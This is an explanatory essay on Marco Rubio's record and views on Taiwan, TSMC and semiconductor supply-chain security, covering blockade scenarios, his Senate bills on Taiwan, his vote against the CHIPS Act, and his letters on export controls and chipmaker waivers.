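# Marco Rubio on Taiwan, TSMC and the security of the semiconductor supply chain

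## Why Taiwan's chip factories matter to the United States

Marco Rubio is the US Secretary of State and National Security Advisor. As a senator from Florida from 2011 to January 2025, he worked on Taiwan and semiconductors. His views on both are unusually important because he now helps run American policy towards Taiwan, whose factories make most of the processors that American AI companies use.

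Taiwan's most advanced chip factories belong to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the world's largest foundry, which is a company that makes chips to its customers' designs and sells none of its own. Morris Chang founded TSMC in 1987 on the bet that other firms would rather design chips than build factories for them, and he was right. A commentary from the Stimson Center, a Washington foreign-policy institute, points out that American designers such as Nvidia and Qualcomm save tens of billions of dollars by not owning chip factories, or fabs, and spend the money on research instead. This arrangement made American firms dominant in chip design, but it also left them dependent on factories on an island that China claims.

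### From an American design to an American data centre

Nvidia introduced its Blackwell line of processors in 2024 for training and running AI models. Its engineers design the circuits, mostly in the United States, and send the designs to TSMC as data. TSMC prints each design in layers onto a thin disc of silicon called a wafer. The finest layers require extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. After some months of printing, TSMC cuts the wafer into individual pieces called dies.

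A bare die needs advanced packaging before a data centre can use it. Packaging joins several dies and stacks of fast memory on a single base, close enough together for data to move between them quickly. Much of that memory comes from South Korea. Packaging needs its own factories, and a shortage of them can delay finished processors however many wafers TSMC makes. *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan* (Qin and Yang, 2026) describes how TSMC is turning sugarcane fields around the small city of Taibao into one of the world's largest packaging sites to ease a global bottleneck in AI chips.

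The last manufacturing step is assembling the server. The Taipei Times (2024) reported that Hon Hai, the Taiwanese electronics manufacturer also known as Foxconn, was expanding production of Blackwell servers in Taiwan, the United States and Mexico in late 2024. The finished servers then go to an American data centre.

A Chinese blockade would halt chip production in Taiwan, though engineers in California could go on designing chips and data centres could go on using the processors they already had. Taiwan's fabs run day and night on electricity, and the island imports almost 98 percent of its energy and can store only a limited amount, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Taiwan Trade and Economic Relations* (2026). The fabs also need foreign materials, such as helium. Qatar produces about a third of the world's helium, and when the war in Iran halted production there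 in 2026, chipmakers far from the fighting ran short, according to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026). Packaging lines would also stop, because they need imported memory.

Finished chips are light and valuable enough to ship by air, so a blockade of the seaports alone would cut off the factories' supplies before it stopped their exports. A blockade that also closed the airspace would stop both at once. Server plants in Texas or Mexico would keep working until their stock of processors ran out. They might have little time to build up that stock, because US and Taiwanese military officials have warned that China could impose a blockade within "a matter of hours", according to a congressional commission report covered by the Taipei Times (2025).

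### How much of the supply is in Taiwan

The percentages politicians quote for Taiwan's chip industry do not all measure the same thing. The best current figure comes from the Congressional Research Service, which reported in November 2026 that factories in Taiwan make about 90 percent of the world's advanced chips. TSMC accounts for nearly all of that share, since Taiwan's other foundries concentrate on older kinds of chip.

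TSMC's share of the whole foundry business is lower, because that business includes legacy chips, the older chips used in cars and appliances. The research firm TrendForce put it at a record 72.5 percent in the second quarter of 2026, Focus Taiwan reported. TrendForce also found that Taiwan had 71 percent of the world's advanced factory capacity in 2021 and will have 58 percent in 2030, against 22 percent for the United States, according to Evertiq (2025). TrendForce counts the 7-nanometre generation and later ones as advanced. Smaller numbers mean newer processes, though they are names more than measurements. Taiwan's share is larger under a narrower definition limited to the chips that AI companies most want.

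In 2024, before TSMC's first Arizona fab had reached volume production, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo estimated that the United States bought 92 percent of its leading-edge chips from TSMC in Taiwan. In January 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave a higher figure, 97 percent of high-end chips, which a New York Times article carried by The Spokesman-Review described as slightly above industry estimates.

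TSMC has one working fab in Arizona so far. It has made 4-nanometre chips in volume since late 2024, with yields (the share of usable chips) comparable to those in Taiwan, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona*. GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) reports that Apple alone is taking more than 100 million chips from it in 2026. These chips are for phones, tablets and watches, and one device can contain several. The second fab's building is complete, but TSMC does not expect to make 3-nanometre chips there in volume until the second half of 2027. A third fab should follow by the end of the decade. TSMC broke ground on the fifth on December 4, 2026, and has given no production date for it.

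TSMC's Phoenix fab can make wafers for a 4-nanometre-class AI processor such as Blackwell, but the company's existing advanced packaging plants are in Taiwan. It began early construction of its first Arizona packaging plant only in 2026. Wafers from Phoenix that need TSMC's packaging must be shipped to Taiwan before they can become AI processors, and a blockade would trap them there.

TSMC is also advancing its production in Taiwan. It already sells 2-nanometre chips, two generations ahead of those made in Phoenix, and its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said on the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that the company was building 13 leading-edge and packaging fabs on the island. Even after TSMC finishes every fab in its announced $265 billion Arizona programme, the state will have only around 30 percent of the company's capacity at 2 nanometres and below.

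### Stopped, destroyed or captured

Warnings about "losing Taiwan" often run together three outcomes that would have quite different effects on AI.

In the mildest scenario, the chips stop flowing but the factories survive. American AI companies would keep the computing power they had and lose most of what they had on order. This would hurt more with each month, because they are planning for constant growth. Chinese AI companies would lose fewer of the best chips, since US export controls already deny them many of these. They would still lose some, because Chinese firms have reportedly used proxies to get around the controls. The Congressional Research Service lists Huawei's Ascend 910 AI processors among the chips that TSMC made as a result. China's wider electronics industry also buys Taiwanese chips, over $100 billion worth in 2021. But in AI alone, a stoppage would probably set the United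 States back further than China, at least at first.

Destroying the fabs would have the same immediate effect, and it would last for years. Wei told investors that it now takes five to seven years to develop a new process, build the capacity and bring it to volume. Rebuilding a fab for a process that TSMC already knows would be quicker, but the company's first Phoenix fab, announced in 2020, did not reach volume production until late 2024, even in peacetime and with TSMC's Taiwanese engineers available to help. After a war, every chipmaker would be ordering the same machines from the same few suppliers. The United States would still have the Arizona plants and whatever Intel and Samsung could make. China would have captured no working fabs and would have only its own foundries, which lag behind TSMC.

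Only the third possibility, that China takes the factories in working order, could reverse the two countries' positions. American companies would then need Beijing's permission to buy the processors they depend on, and Chinese developers would get priority.

Captured factories probably wouldn't keep working for long. TSMC names Applied Materials, ASM, ASML, Lam Research, KLA and Tokyo Electron as long-time suppliers of its tools. These companies are American, Dutch and Japanese, and their machines need spare parts, software and visits from specialists. China dominates the supply of some raw materials, such as gallium and germanium, but it has no substitute for the most advanced of these tools. The engineers who know how to get good yields would also have to stay and co-operate. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, made a similar argument to CNN in 2022, saying an invasion would leave the factories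 inoperable. Liu had an obvious interest in discouraging an invasion, but the dependence he described is real. It is uncertain how long a captured factory could run on the parts and chemicals already in its stores, but even a few months of output would be of considerable value to Chinese AI.

Published estimates of economic loss mostly concern the first two outcomes. A US government analysis put the cost of a blockade to the world economy at up to $2.5 trillion. Bloomberg's economists projected $5 trillion for a blockade, and about twice that for a war that drew in the United States. A confidential 2022 report for the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group, warned that a complete cut-off of Taiwan's chips could bring the worst economic crisis since the Great Depression, according to SemiWiki's summary of New York Times reporting. Bessent used the phrase "an economic apocalypse"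 for both a blockade and the destruction of the factories.

These numbers are best read as orders of magnitude because they depend on how long the disruption lasts, whether other countries impose sanctions and whether there is fighting. They also cover the whole economy, from cars to shipping, so they don't show how much of the loss would fall on AI. None of them covers the cost of China capturing the factories.

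### What the United States has promised Taiwan

American commitments to Taiwan are older than its chip industry. In 1979 the United States switched diplomatic recognition from Taipei to Beijing, and it ended its defence treaty with Taiwan soon afterwards. Congress, worried about the island's safety, passed the Taiwan Relations Act in April 1979, eight years before Chang founded TSMC.

The act provides for the United States to supply Taiwan with enough weapons to defend itself. It also makes it US policy to keep the capacity to resist force or coercion against the island, and to treat any attempt to settle Taiwan's future by other than peaceful means as a matter of "grave concern". The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. “One-China” Policy and Taiwan* (2025) quotes the "grave concern" clause, which includes "boycotts or embargoes". A blockade that cut off the chip supply would fall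 under it. But the act does not promise that the United States would use its capacity to resist.

This silence is known as strategic ambiguity. Defenders usually argue that Beijing cannot rule out American intervention, while Taipei cannot count on it and so has reason not to provoke a war by declaring independence. Critics reply that a threat deters better when the other side is sure of it.

Three years later, while negotiating a communiqué with Beijing about reducing arms sales to Taiwan, President Ronald Reagan had American diplomats give Taiwan's president the Six Assurances. The diplomats said the United States had not agreed to set a date for ending arms sales, consult Beijing on them beforehand, mediate between the two sides, revise the Taiwan Relations Act or take a position on who has sovereignty over Taiwan. They also said it would never press Taiwan to negotiate with Beijing.

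How firmly the Six Assurances bind a president today is debatable. Most are written in the past tense, and "we have not agreed" is a weaker commitment than "we will not agree". Congress has referred to the assurances in 11 laws since 2017 without settling the question, according to the Congressional Research Service's *President Reagan's Six Assurances to Taiwan* (2026).

Both documents form part of the US one-China policy, along with three joint communiqués concluded with Beijing between 1972 and 1982. The United States recognises the People's Republic as the sole legal government of China. It "acknowledges" the Chinese position that Taiwan is part of China, but does not endorse it. Beijing's own one-China principle goes much further and holds that Taiwan is an inalienable part of China. In practice, the United States supports the status quo and opposes any attempt by either side to change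 it by force or coercion. The State Department repeated that position in January 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Taiwan* (2026).

### The silicon shield

These commitments do not mention semiconductors. The idea that chips protect Taiwan is known as the silicon shield. According to this idea, China will not attack because doing so would wreck an industry its own economy needs, and if it did attack, the United States and others would defend Taiwan to keep the chips coming.

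Export controls have weakened the first claim, at least for AI, because a country that cannot buy the best chips has less to lose if the supply stops. Matthew Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in the first Trump administration, has objected more broadly that Chinese leaders may not weigh the costs of a war the way people in democracies expect.

The second claim depends on how much the United States needs Taiwan, which is why American pressure to move production off the island causes such unease there. The Stimson Center argues that co-operation on AI could strengthen the shield by giving Washington a larger stake in Taiwan's safety. The United States still depends on Taiwan, since Arizona has one working fab and no finished packaging plant. That is a reason to care about Taiwan, but not necessarily to fight for it. A war over the factories could easily destroy them, so an American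 president who cared only about chips might prefer to bargain with Beijing.

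## Rubio's case for deterring an attack on Taiwan, in the Senate to 2024

As a senator, Rubio argued for defending Taiwan mostly on two grounds: China would attack once an attack looked worthwhile, and American alliances would collapse if the United States let the attack succeed. Chips were a very small part of his case. Of his main Taiwan bills, only the earliest became law, and Congress passed the House's version of it.

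### Visits and recognition

Washington had long limited official visits to and from Taiwan so as not to provoke Beijing. Rubio introduced the Taiwan Travel Act in September 2016 to encourage them, but it got no further than the Foreign Relations Committee, according to LegiList's *Taiwan Travel Act* (2016). He tried again in May 2017 with five other senators from both parties. By then, House members Steve Chabot, Brad Sherman and Ed Royce had introduced their own bill, which was the one that passed. In *Full Senate Unanimously Passes Taiwan Travel Act*, the Formosan Association for Public Affairs (FAPA), a Taiwanese-American lobby group, thanked Rubio for leading the effort in the Senate, which seems fair even though he was not the author of the law.

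Trump signed the act on March 16, 2018, the last day before it would have taken effect without his signature. Hsiao (2018) stressed in *Fortnightly Review* that it only states what US policy "should" be. Under that policy, US officials at all levels would be free to visit Taiwan, and senior Taiwanese officials to visit the United States, but the act does not require any president to send or receive anyone. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Taiwan Travel Act* (2018) therefore judged the act only as important as Trump chose to make it.

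Rubio then introduced a stronger bill, the Taiwan Relations Reinforcement Act, in October 2020 with Jeff Merkley, an Oregon Democrat. He called Taiwan "a fellow democracy and an important security partner", according to Merkley's office in *Rubio, Merkley Introduce Legislation to Strengthen U.S.-Taiwan Relations*. The 2021 text of the *Taiwan Relations Reinforcement Act* would have required the president to set up a government-wide task force on Taiwan. It would also have required the Senate to confirm the head of the American Institute in Taiwan, the unofficial US embassy. Its boldest clause would have barred federal agencies from recognising Beijing's claim to the island, "formally or informally", without the assent of Taiwan's people. The one-China policy already withholds that recognition, but a president can change the policy alone, and the bill would have made it illegal to do so without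 that assent.

The bill's only finding on trade is that Taiwan was the tenth-largest market for American exports in 2019, and the findings leave out the chips the United States buys from Taiwan. Rubio and Merkley introduced the bill three times, and LegiScan's *Taiwan Relations Reinforcement Act of 2023* (2023) shows no action on the last version after the Senate sent it to committee.

### Weapons

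Rubio urged the United States to build up Taiwan's own defences in September 2020, according to Focus Taiwan's *Senator urges U.S. to boost Taiwan's defense against Chinese invasion* (2020). He introduced a bill to do this in May 2022, about ten weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. He warned that an invasion of Taiwan "could happen within this decade" and said his bill would make Xi Jinping "think twice", the Taipei Times reported in *US bill aims to fast-track arms sales*.

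The *Taiwan Peace through Strength Act of 2022* was Rubio's most detailed plan, and he introduced it alone. It would have required the Defense Secretary to review American war plans for Taiwan every year, including a strategy against a "fait accompli", an invasion that would leave the island occupied before the United States could respond. The administration would have had to keep a list of weapons cleared in advance for sale, speed up Taiwan's orders, and stop holding them back so that several could be bundled together. Manufacturers would have built Taiwan's weapons first, even when other customers had signed earlier. Taiwan could have received $2 billion a year in military grants for ten years if it matched the money dollar for dollar.

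Rubio also wanted to amend the Taiwan Relations Act, which has made it US policy since 1979 to supply Taiwan with "arms of a defensive character". His bill would have changed this to arms "conducive to the deterrence of acts of aggression" by China's army, and it states that these could be offensive weapons. China would have objected strongly, since the "defensive" wording is one of the few limits on US arms sales to Taiwan.

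The last clause would have barred every company with a Pentagon contract from doing any business in China. American chipmakers, aircraft makers and software companies that supplied the military would have had to give up their Chinese customers. Such a broad ban was never likely to pass, and in the *Taiwan Peace through Strength Act of 2023* Rubio narrowed it to business with firms that the Chinese state or Communist Party owns or controls. He also dropped the grants and added a fund to stockpile munitions before a war. Both versions died in committee, according to LegiScan's records for 2022 and 2023.

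Some of what he wanted became law anyway. The annual defence act that Congress passed in December 2022 authorised up to $2 billion in grants and loans for Taiwan's weapons. It also told officials to speed up the island's orders without bundling them, Taiwan News reported. The second provision is close to Rubio's wording, but how much credit he deserves is unclear. James Risch, the senior Republican on the Foreign Relations Committee, had proposed $2 billion a year in November 2021, six months before Rubio did. Rubio's bill and a September amendment to the defence bill, printed in the Congressional Record (2022), both refer to measures that would "thwart an invasion". Senators borrow freely from one another's drafts, so the match does not show who wrote the phrase first.

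### Sanctions

Rubio introduced the first version of the Taiwan Protection and National Resilience Act on December 15, 2022, the day the Senate passed that defence act, according to ProPublica's page on the bill. He reintroduced it on March 30, 2023, with Gary Peters, a Democrat from Michigan. It was a planning bill and would not itself have imposed sanctions.

The *Taiwan Protection and National Resilience Act of 2023* set out the planning in two stages. The State and Defense Departments would have had 180 days to report which American goods China relies on and where federal purchasing relies on China. The Treasury would then have had another 180 days to produce a sanctions strategy for an invasion of Taiwan or any coercion, including a blockade, that cut off its access to sea lanes, airspace or telecommunications. The strategy would have included ways to keep oil and munitions from China's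 army and to stop China from evading sanctions through third countries. A further report would have recommended how to make American industry less dependent on China.

The bill concerns a blockade of Taiwan, but the American weak points it names are drug ingredients, rare earths and metals, all of which the United States buys from China. Semiconductors do not appear, although a blockade would cut them off first. Senator Gary Peters's office promised in *Peters Announces New Bipartisan, Bicameral Bill to Formulate U.S. Response* that the strategy would examine how an invasion would affect the United States, but the bill's text contains no such requirement. Rubio's statement in the same release is about "our nation's reliance on China's genocidal regime".

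The committee approved the bill by unanimous voice vote on June 8, 2023, according to FAPA's *Taiwan Protection and National Resilience Act Clears Senate Committee* (2023). The committee had added clauses stating that the bill neither changed the one-China policy nor authorised force. The full Senate never voted on the bill. Congress Docket's *Taiwan Protection and National Resilience Act of 2023* (2023) lists no action after June 13, when the bill was placed on the Senate calendar.

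In 2024, Dan Sullivan and Tammy Duckworth proposed a harsher bill that would have made sanctions mandatory if China attacked, according to Sullivan's office in *Sullivan & Duckworth Introduce Bipartisan S.T.A.N.D with Taiwan Act of 2024* (2024). Rubio's idea of planning sanctions in advance outlasted his time in the Senate. In May 2026, the office of Representative Young Kim (2026) announced a House bill that would create a task force to do much the same planning.

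### The equation

Rubio explained the reasoning behind these bills in a Fox News interview, apparently in early December 2021. He said China had not invaded because its leaders believed the costs were "heavier than the benefits", and that the United States had to make sure "that equation remains that way". He repeated the argument to senators as Secretary of State in May 2025, saying that an attack had to cost "more than what it's worth", Focus Taiwan reported.

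It is worth writing the equation out. Let V be what holding Taiwan is worth to Beijing, p the chance that an attack succeeds, and C what the attempt would cost. On Rubio's account, China attacks when

pV > C.

The United States can therefore try to deter an attack by lowering p, China's chance of success, or by raising C, the harm China would suffer. Sisson (2022), writing for the Brookings Institution, distinguishes deterrence by denial, which means convincing China that it would not win, from deterrence by punishment, which means convincing it that winning would do it too much harm. Rubio's weapons bill relied mostly on denial and his sanctions bill on punishment. In this simple model, halving p deters China as much as doubling C.

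In the interview, Rubio worried most about p. He said China was developing weapons to keep American aircraft carriers away from Taiwan, and the United States needed the technology to defeat those weapons. Speakers on a military podcast, in a transcript that the 106th Rescue Wing published, argued instead for moving from denial towards punishment because China's growing strength had shifted the balance of power. They thought Americans relied on denial by default because it had worked for so long.

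Rubio's equation leaves out what happens if China waits. A government might start a war it expects to be very damaging if it thinks Taiwan is slipping away for good, so the equation should compare attacking now with not attacking. The podcast speakers attribute part of China's aggressiveness to Taiwan's drift away from the mainland. This is awkward for Rubio, because his first two bills brought Washington and Taipei closer, and the Foreign Policy Research Institute listed the Travel Act among the events that had caused Beijing to lash out. Moves towards recognition could make waiting less attractive to China, even as arms and sanctions plans make an attack less attractive.

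### What losing Taiwan would do to alliances

Rubio also appealed to American credibility in the interview, saying that if China took Taiwan by force and the United States was "incapable or unwilling" to respond, "that is the end" of its alliances in Asia and "all over the world". In Fox News' *Sen. Rubio on US Destroyer sailing through Taiwan Strait*, he said that sending warships near Taiwan showed China that the American commitment was serious and reassured the Taiwanese.

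This argument does not depend on Taiwan's chips, and it is overstated. The United States let South Vietnam fall in 1975, and its alliances with Japan, South Korea and western Europe survived. Taiwan no longer has an American defence treaty, so allies that do have one could see their case as different. They would also draw different conclusions if the United States proved "incapable" rather than "unwilling". Japan could perhaps live with an American decision to stay out of a war over Taiwan. An American defeat so close to Japan's islands would be far more frightening, because it would show that the treaty might not protect Japan even if Washington honoured it.

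### Chips as a cost and as a prize

The Fox News article also reports Rubio's argument that the United States must stop China from gaining a monopoly on semiconductors, but the wording is the reporter's. None of Rubio's remarks quoted in the article mention chips, and neither does his 2022 weapons bill or his sanctions bill.

Other senators explicitly linked Taiwan's security to semiconductors. At a hearing on December 8, 2021, published as the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The Future of U.S. Policy on Taiwan* (2022), Risch warned that "semiconductor supply chains would fall into China's hands". Rubio sat on the committee but is not among the senators listed as present. That same week, in Fox Business' *Sen. Rubio says US dependence on China is creating policy*, he accused American companies and investors of putting Chinese profits before their own country.

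Rubio does not say where chips fit in his equation, and they could go on either side. They raise C if a war would cut Chinese industry off from the chips it needs. In 2022, Chinese chipmakers could supply only about 6 percent of what the country's consumer electronics industry needed, and TSMC made 70 percent of the rest, or about two-thirds of the total, according to the Stimson Center's *Semiconductors and Taiwan's "Silicon Shield"* (2022). The Hudson Institute's *Heart to Heart* treats this dependence as a check on Chinese aggression, but the check weakens as China learns to make its own chips. Pottinger's doubt about how Chinese leaders weigh costs applies both to this check and to Rubio's whole equation. If Xi values unification enough for its own sake, the ruin of China's electronics industry may not stop him.

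Taiwan's chips raise V if China could take the factories. One senator said in April 2022 that it was "no secret" that China wanted Taiwan's semiconductor industry, according to the Congressional Record. A sceptical 2021 commentary in the Taipei Times listed soldiers forcing the fabs to keep working at gunpoint among the scenarios "being spun" about Taiwan. The sceptics have the stronger argument, because captured fabs would soon need foreign parts and specialists.

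However, China could gain from a war without capturing one working fab, because a halt in production would probably set American AI back further than China's. In Rubio's terms, this gain is part of V, and it has grown with the AI industry. Fabs in Arizona would reduce it while leaving China as dependent on Taiwan as before. They might also make Beijing doubt that the United States would fight for Taiwan, which would raise p.

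### Defending Trump in July 2024

In an interview published in July 2024, Trump said that Taiwan should pay the United States for its defence and complained that it had taken America's chip business. The remarks were awkward for Rubio, who had argued for deterring an attack on Taiwan and had just been a finalist to be Trump's running mate. Reporters asked him about them at the Republican convention in Milwaukee on July 18, and Nathan Layne of Reuters reported his answers in *Rubio says Trump will continue to back Taiwan in a second term*.

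Rubio said Taiwan should spend more on defence because of the "existential threat" it faced. He expected Trump to "continue to support Taiwan", as in his first term, and said he was not worried about American support. The Reuters report contains no comments from him about chips.

Rubio's position on Taiwan's defense spending was consistent. His 2021 bill with Merkley said Washington should urge Taiwan to invest more in its own forces, and his 2022 bill made American grants depend on matching funds. But Trump had talked about Taiwan paying the United States, and Rubio answered as if Trump had meant Taiwan paying for its own weapons. Robert O'Brien, one of Trump's former national security advisers, had interpreted the remark in much the same way a day earlier.

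The answer fits less well with Rubio's 2021 warning that American alliances would end everywhere if the United States proved unwilling to defend Taiwan. His party's nominee was now raising doubts about that willingness. Rubio based his reassurance on Trump's first-term record and added that he couldn't "speak for the Trump presidency".

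## Rubio's Senate record on chip subsidies and China's access to chips

Rubio discussed chips mainly when he argued about Chinese industry, and rarely when he argued for defending Taiwan. He wanted the government to help pay for American chip factories and to keep American technology out of Chinese ones. In July 2022 he voted against the CHIPS and Science Act, which provides about $52.7 billion for domestic chip manufacturing and research, because he thought it did too little to keep the technology from reaching China.

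### The vote against the CHIPS and Science Act

Rubio supported subsidies in principle. He said on television on July 27, 2022 that the United States would never make enough semiconductors "if we don't help", because Chinese state subsidies let competitors undercut American firms (Fox Business, *Marco Rubio warns chips bill has loopholes that benefit China*).

This reasoning makes sense for legacy chips, which China's subsidised foundries can make. In leading-edge chips, American factories' main rivals were TSMC and Samsung, and the best reason to subsidise new fabs was that so much of the world's capacity was in Taiwan. Rubio does not mention Taiwan in the remarks Fox Business printed.

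He said the bill contained "a massive loophole" that would let companies take public money and keep building chips in China. He also said it had weakened the protections for research, so China could steal more of what American taxpayers paid for. He predicted that stories about both would eventually come out, and that people would then "remember this bill".

The Senate had held a procedural vote the day before. The Congressional Record lists 64 senators in favour and 32 against. Those against were Rubio, 30 other Republicans and Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats. Seventeen Republicans voted yes. Risch, who had warned a few months earlier that China could capture semiconductor supply chains by taking Taiwan, voted no with Rubio, so senators who worried about Taiwan's chips did not always support building American ones. The bill passed on July 27 by 64 votes to 33.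 Florida Politics counted 33 Republicans against it, but one of the 33 was Sanders.

Two weeks later Rubio toured the SkyWater chip plant near Kissimmee, Florida, and defended his vote against the new law at a roundtable there with semiconductor executives, several of whom praised the law. He told them that the government sometimes has to override the market and that chips were a key example. Afterwards he told reporters that he strongly supported "government investment in this field", but that big chip companies had got the law "watered down" to suit their business model.

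Florida Politics also paraphrases him as saying that the risk of Chinese theft was too great for the United States to invest at the time. That is a harder line than he took in his quoted remarks, where he asked only for "additional security requirements" in return for the money. He was then running for re-election, and his likely opponent, the Democrat Val Demings, strongly supported the act.

### What the law allows in China

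The law was stricter than Rubio's description of it. Companies that accept the subsidies must limit the expansion of their manufacturing in China for at least a decade (Lim 2023, *How TSMC and other firms making the most advanced semiconductors are getting*). The Commerce Department specified those limits in a September 2023 rule. A subsidised company may expand the capacity of an advanced plant in China by no more than 5 percent, and that of an older plant by no more than 10 percent. It may build a new plant there for legacy chips only if at least 85 percent of the output serves the Chinese market. The rule also restricts joint research and technology licensing with certain Chinese organisations, and the department can reclaim the whole grant from a company that breaks the terms.

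So there was a loophole, but a fairly narrow one. The law stops most growth in China while letting existing factories carry on.

TSMC's case is almost exactly what Rubio predicted, a company taking public money while the Commerce Department lets it make chips in China. The department awarded TSMC up to $6.6 billion for its Arizona fabs in November 2024, and the company still makes chips in Nanjing and Shanghai. Since January 2026 it has equipped the Nanjing plant under an annual licence from the same department, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Grants TSMC Annual Licence To Import US Chipmaking Tools into China*. But the harm looks small, because the Nanjing plant makes 16-nanometre and older chips and brought in about 2.4 percent of TSMC's revenue in 2024. The Trump administration, in which Rubio serves, granted the licence.

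His prediction about theft is harder to check, because thefts of research often come to light years later, if at all, and a stolen process would be difficult to trace to a particular federal grant. One reason Rubio gave for expecting China to steal more, that there would be "more of it available for them to steal", also applies to any successful research programme, including the better-protected one he said he wanted.

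### Nvidia's weaker chips

By the time the government began paying the subsidies, Rubio was pressing the Commerce Department on export controls. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs them, had issued a rule on October 7, 2022 restricting sales to China of the best AI processors and of the tools for making advanced chips. For processors and other logic chips, the limit on tools was about 16 nanometres, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel, Samsung, and SK hynix hit by another abrupt US policy change*. The rule also covered tools for making the finer grades of DRAM (working memory) and NAND flash (storage) with 128 or more layers.

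Rubio wrote to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo about this rule on May 30, 2023. He called it "a step forward" but complained that companies were getting around it (Office of Senator Marco Rubio, 2023). Nvidia was selling downgraded processors in China that stayed just inside the limits. Rubio accepted that these made work slower and more expensive for Chinese users, but said they were still better than anything made in China and so let Chinese developers continue AI work that threatened American security. He added that Chinese firms were reportedly combining weaker chips for the computing power they needed.

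If a downgraded chip has two-thirds of the original's computing power, a Chinese developer can match an American one's raw computing power by buying three chips for every two the American buys, and spending more on chips and electricity. Some of that power is lost because three chips are harder to coordinate than two, but a rich company might well pay the extra. Rubio was in effect comparing the chips China could buy with the ones it could make, and by that standard a control fails whenever the imported chip is better than the domestic one. A looser standard would count the control as a success if it made Chinese AI slower and more expensive, which Rubio agreed it did. The choice between these standards has mattered again since 2025, as the Trump administration has decided which Nvidia chips China may buy.

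The Biden administration came to agree with much of Rubio's complaint. Lim reported on October 16, 2023 that the administration was preparing to close the gap Nvidia was using, and the administration published the new rules the next day. It is unclear whether Rubio's letter influenced them.

Rubio was also impatient with BIS. Seven months after issuing the rule, BIS had not finalized it and had changed it only to add Macau, whose omission Rubio called an embarrassing oversight. He asked whether BIS was delaying the final rule to please South Korean chipmakers, and how far Samsung and SK Hynix had wound down their Chinese operations. The letter links chips to AI more explicitly than his Taiwan bills do, but it does not mention Taiwan.

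### The case against the waivers

Samsung and SK Hynix make memory chips in China and did not intend to wind down production there. One-year waivers from the October 2022 rule let them and TSMC keep bringing controlled American tools into their Chinese factories. In June 2023 the Wall Street Journal reported that BIS would extend the waivers for the foreseeable future. Rubio and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, wrote to Raimondo on June 28 to object.

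In their letter (Office of Senator Marco Rubio, 2023), the senators say the waivers would hand sensitive technology to Beijing "on a silver platter". They argue that modern plants run in China by some of the world's biggest chipmakers would make it easier for Chinese engineers to copy what they saw. As evidence they cite a former Samsung executive whom South Korea had just charged with stealing factory blueprints to build a copy of a Samsung plant in China. The example is weaker than it looks, because an insider can take blueprints to China whether or not his company has a factory there.

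The senators also argued that waivers hurt the American, Dutch and Japanese firms that obeyed the controls, because Korean and Taiwanese firms would take their market share. That is plausible for Micron, the American memory maker that competes with Samsung and SK Hynix. The argument is much weaker for the big Dutch and Japanese toolmakers, which don't compete with chipmakers and benefit when Samsung keeps equipping its plants.

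The senators' letter also cites the share of applications for export licences to China that BIS approved, 94 percent in 2020 and 88 percent in 2021, as evidence that the Biden administration's weakness went beyond the waivers. But 2020 was Donald Trump's last full year in office, so by this measure BIS became slightly stricter under Biden. Both years also came before the October 2022 rule. Approval rates are a poor measure of strictness anyway, because companies seldom apply for licences they expect BIS to refuse.

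Their best point was that the October 2022 rule put no limits on legacy chips, though these make up most chips sold worldwide and China's army can use them too. Rubio had already noted in May that ChangXin Memory Technologies, a Chinese memory maker, was going ahead with a big expansion after confirming that it could still buy American tools for less sophisticated products.

In this letter, Rubio and Hawley mention TSMC only as a Taiwanese firm whose waiver they oppose. They do not discuss Taiwan's security or how much the United States depends on TSMC's factories there.

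### Replies to the senators

BIS went ahead anyway in October 2023, granting Samsung and SK Hynix indefinite waivers and allowing TSMC to keep operating in Nanjing while it waited for a permanent one. Lim pointed out that neither of TSMC's Chinese plants makes its most advanced chips and that Nanjing was expanding production on the 28-nanometre process, which TSMC had introduced in 2011. Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, a history of the industry, told Lim that the controls were meant to limit the transfer of technology to China, "not to cause issues for foreign firms with operations in China".

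This is a good answer for TSMC but a less convincing one for the Korean companies. Their Chinese plants have to keep up with newer generations of memory to stay competitive, and the companies make a significant share of their DRAM and NAND there, according to Tom's Hardware.

It also doesn't answer Rubio's complaint about legacy chips, since he thought the rule should cover chips like the 28-nanometre ones. But an argument from Lucy Chen, an analyst at the Taiwanese firm Isaiah Research, does. She told Lim that if the United States forced TSMC and Samsung out, their customers would turn to Chinese factories, and Washington would have "less control and visibility". This applies most to older chips, because Chinese foundries can already make them. Closing the Nanjing plant without also cutting off the tools that Chinese firms buy would probably have helped the companies Rubio most wanted to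 hold back.

### From waivers to annual licences

The Trump administration ended the waivers in 2025. On August 29, BIS announced that it was closing a "Biden-era loophole" (*Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs*, 2025). It objected that no American-owned fab had the same privilege, a fairness argument like the one Rubio and Hawley had made two years before. The announcement covered Samsung's and SK Hynix's plants, including one in Dalian that SK Hynix had taken over from Intel. Within days, Fortune (2025) reported, American officials told TSMC that its waiver for Nanjing would end too. All the waivers expired on December 31.

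Rubio was Secretary of State by then. According to the Federal Register (2025), the committee that decided to remove the Korean-owned plants included representatives of the State, Defense, Energy and Commerce Departments. That does not show that Rubio pushed for the decision, which Commerce alone announced publicly.

BIS said it would license the companies to run their existing fabs in China, but not to expand capacity or upgrade technology. Business Recorder (2025) carried a Reuters report that Samsung and SK Hynix had received annual licences for 2026, a day before their waivers ran out. TSMC received its licence in January. Under the system BIS (2026) describes, the fab holds the licence through an agent in the United States. It gives the licence number and conditions to its suppliers, which can then ship tools and parts without licences of their own. Day to day, this works much like a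 waiver. The main change is that Washington can refuse a licence each year, which gives it strong leverage over the companies.

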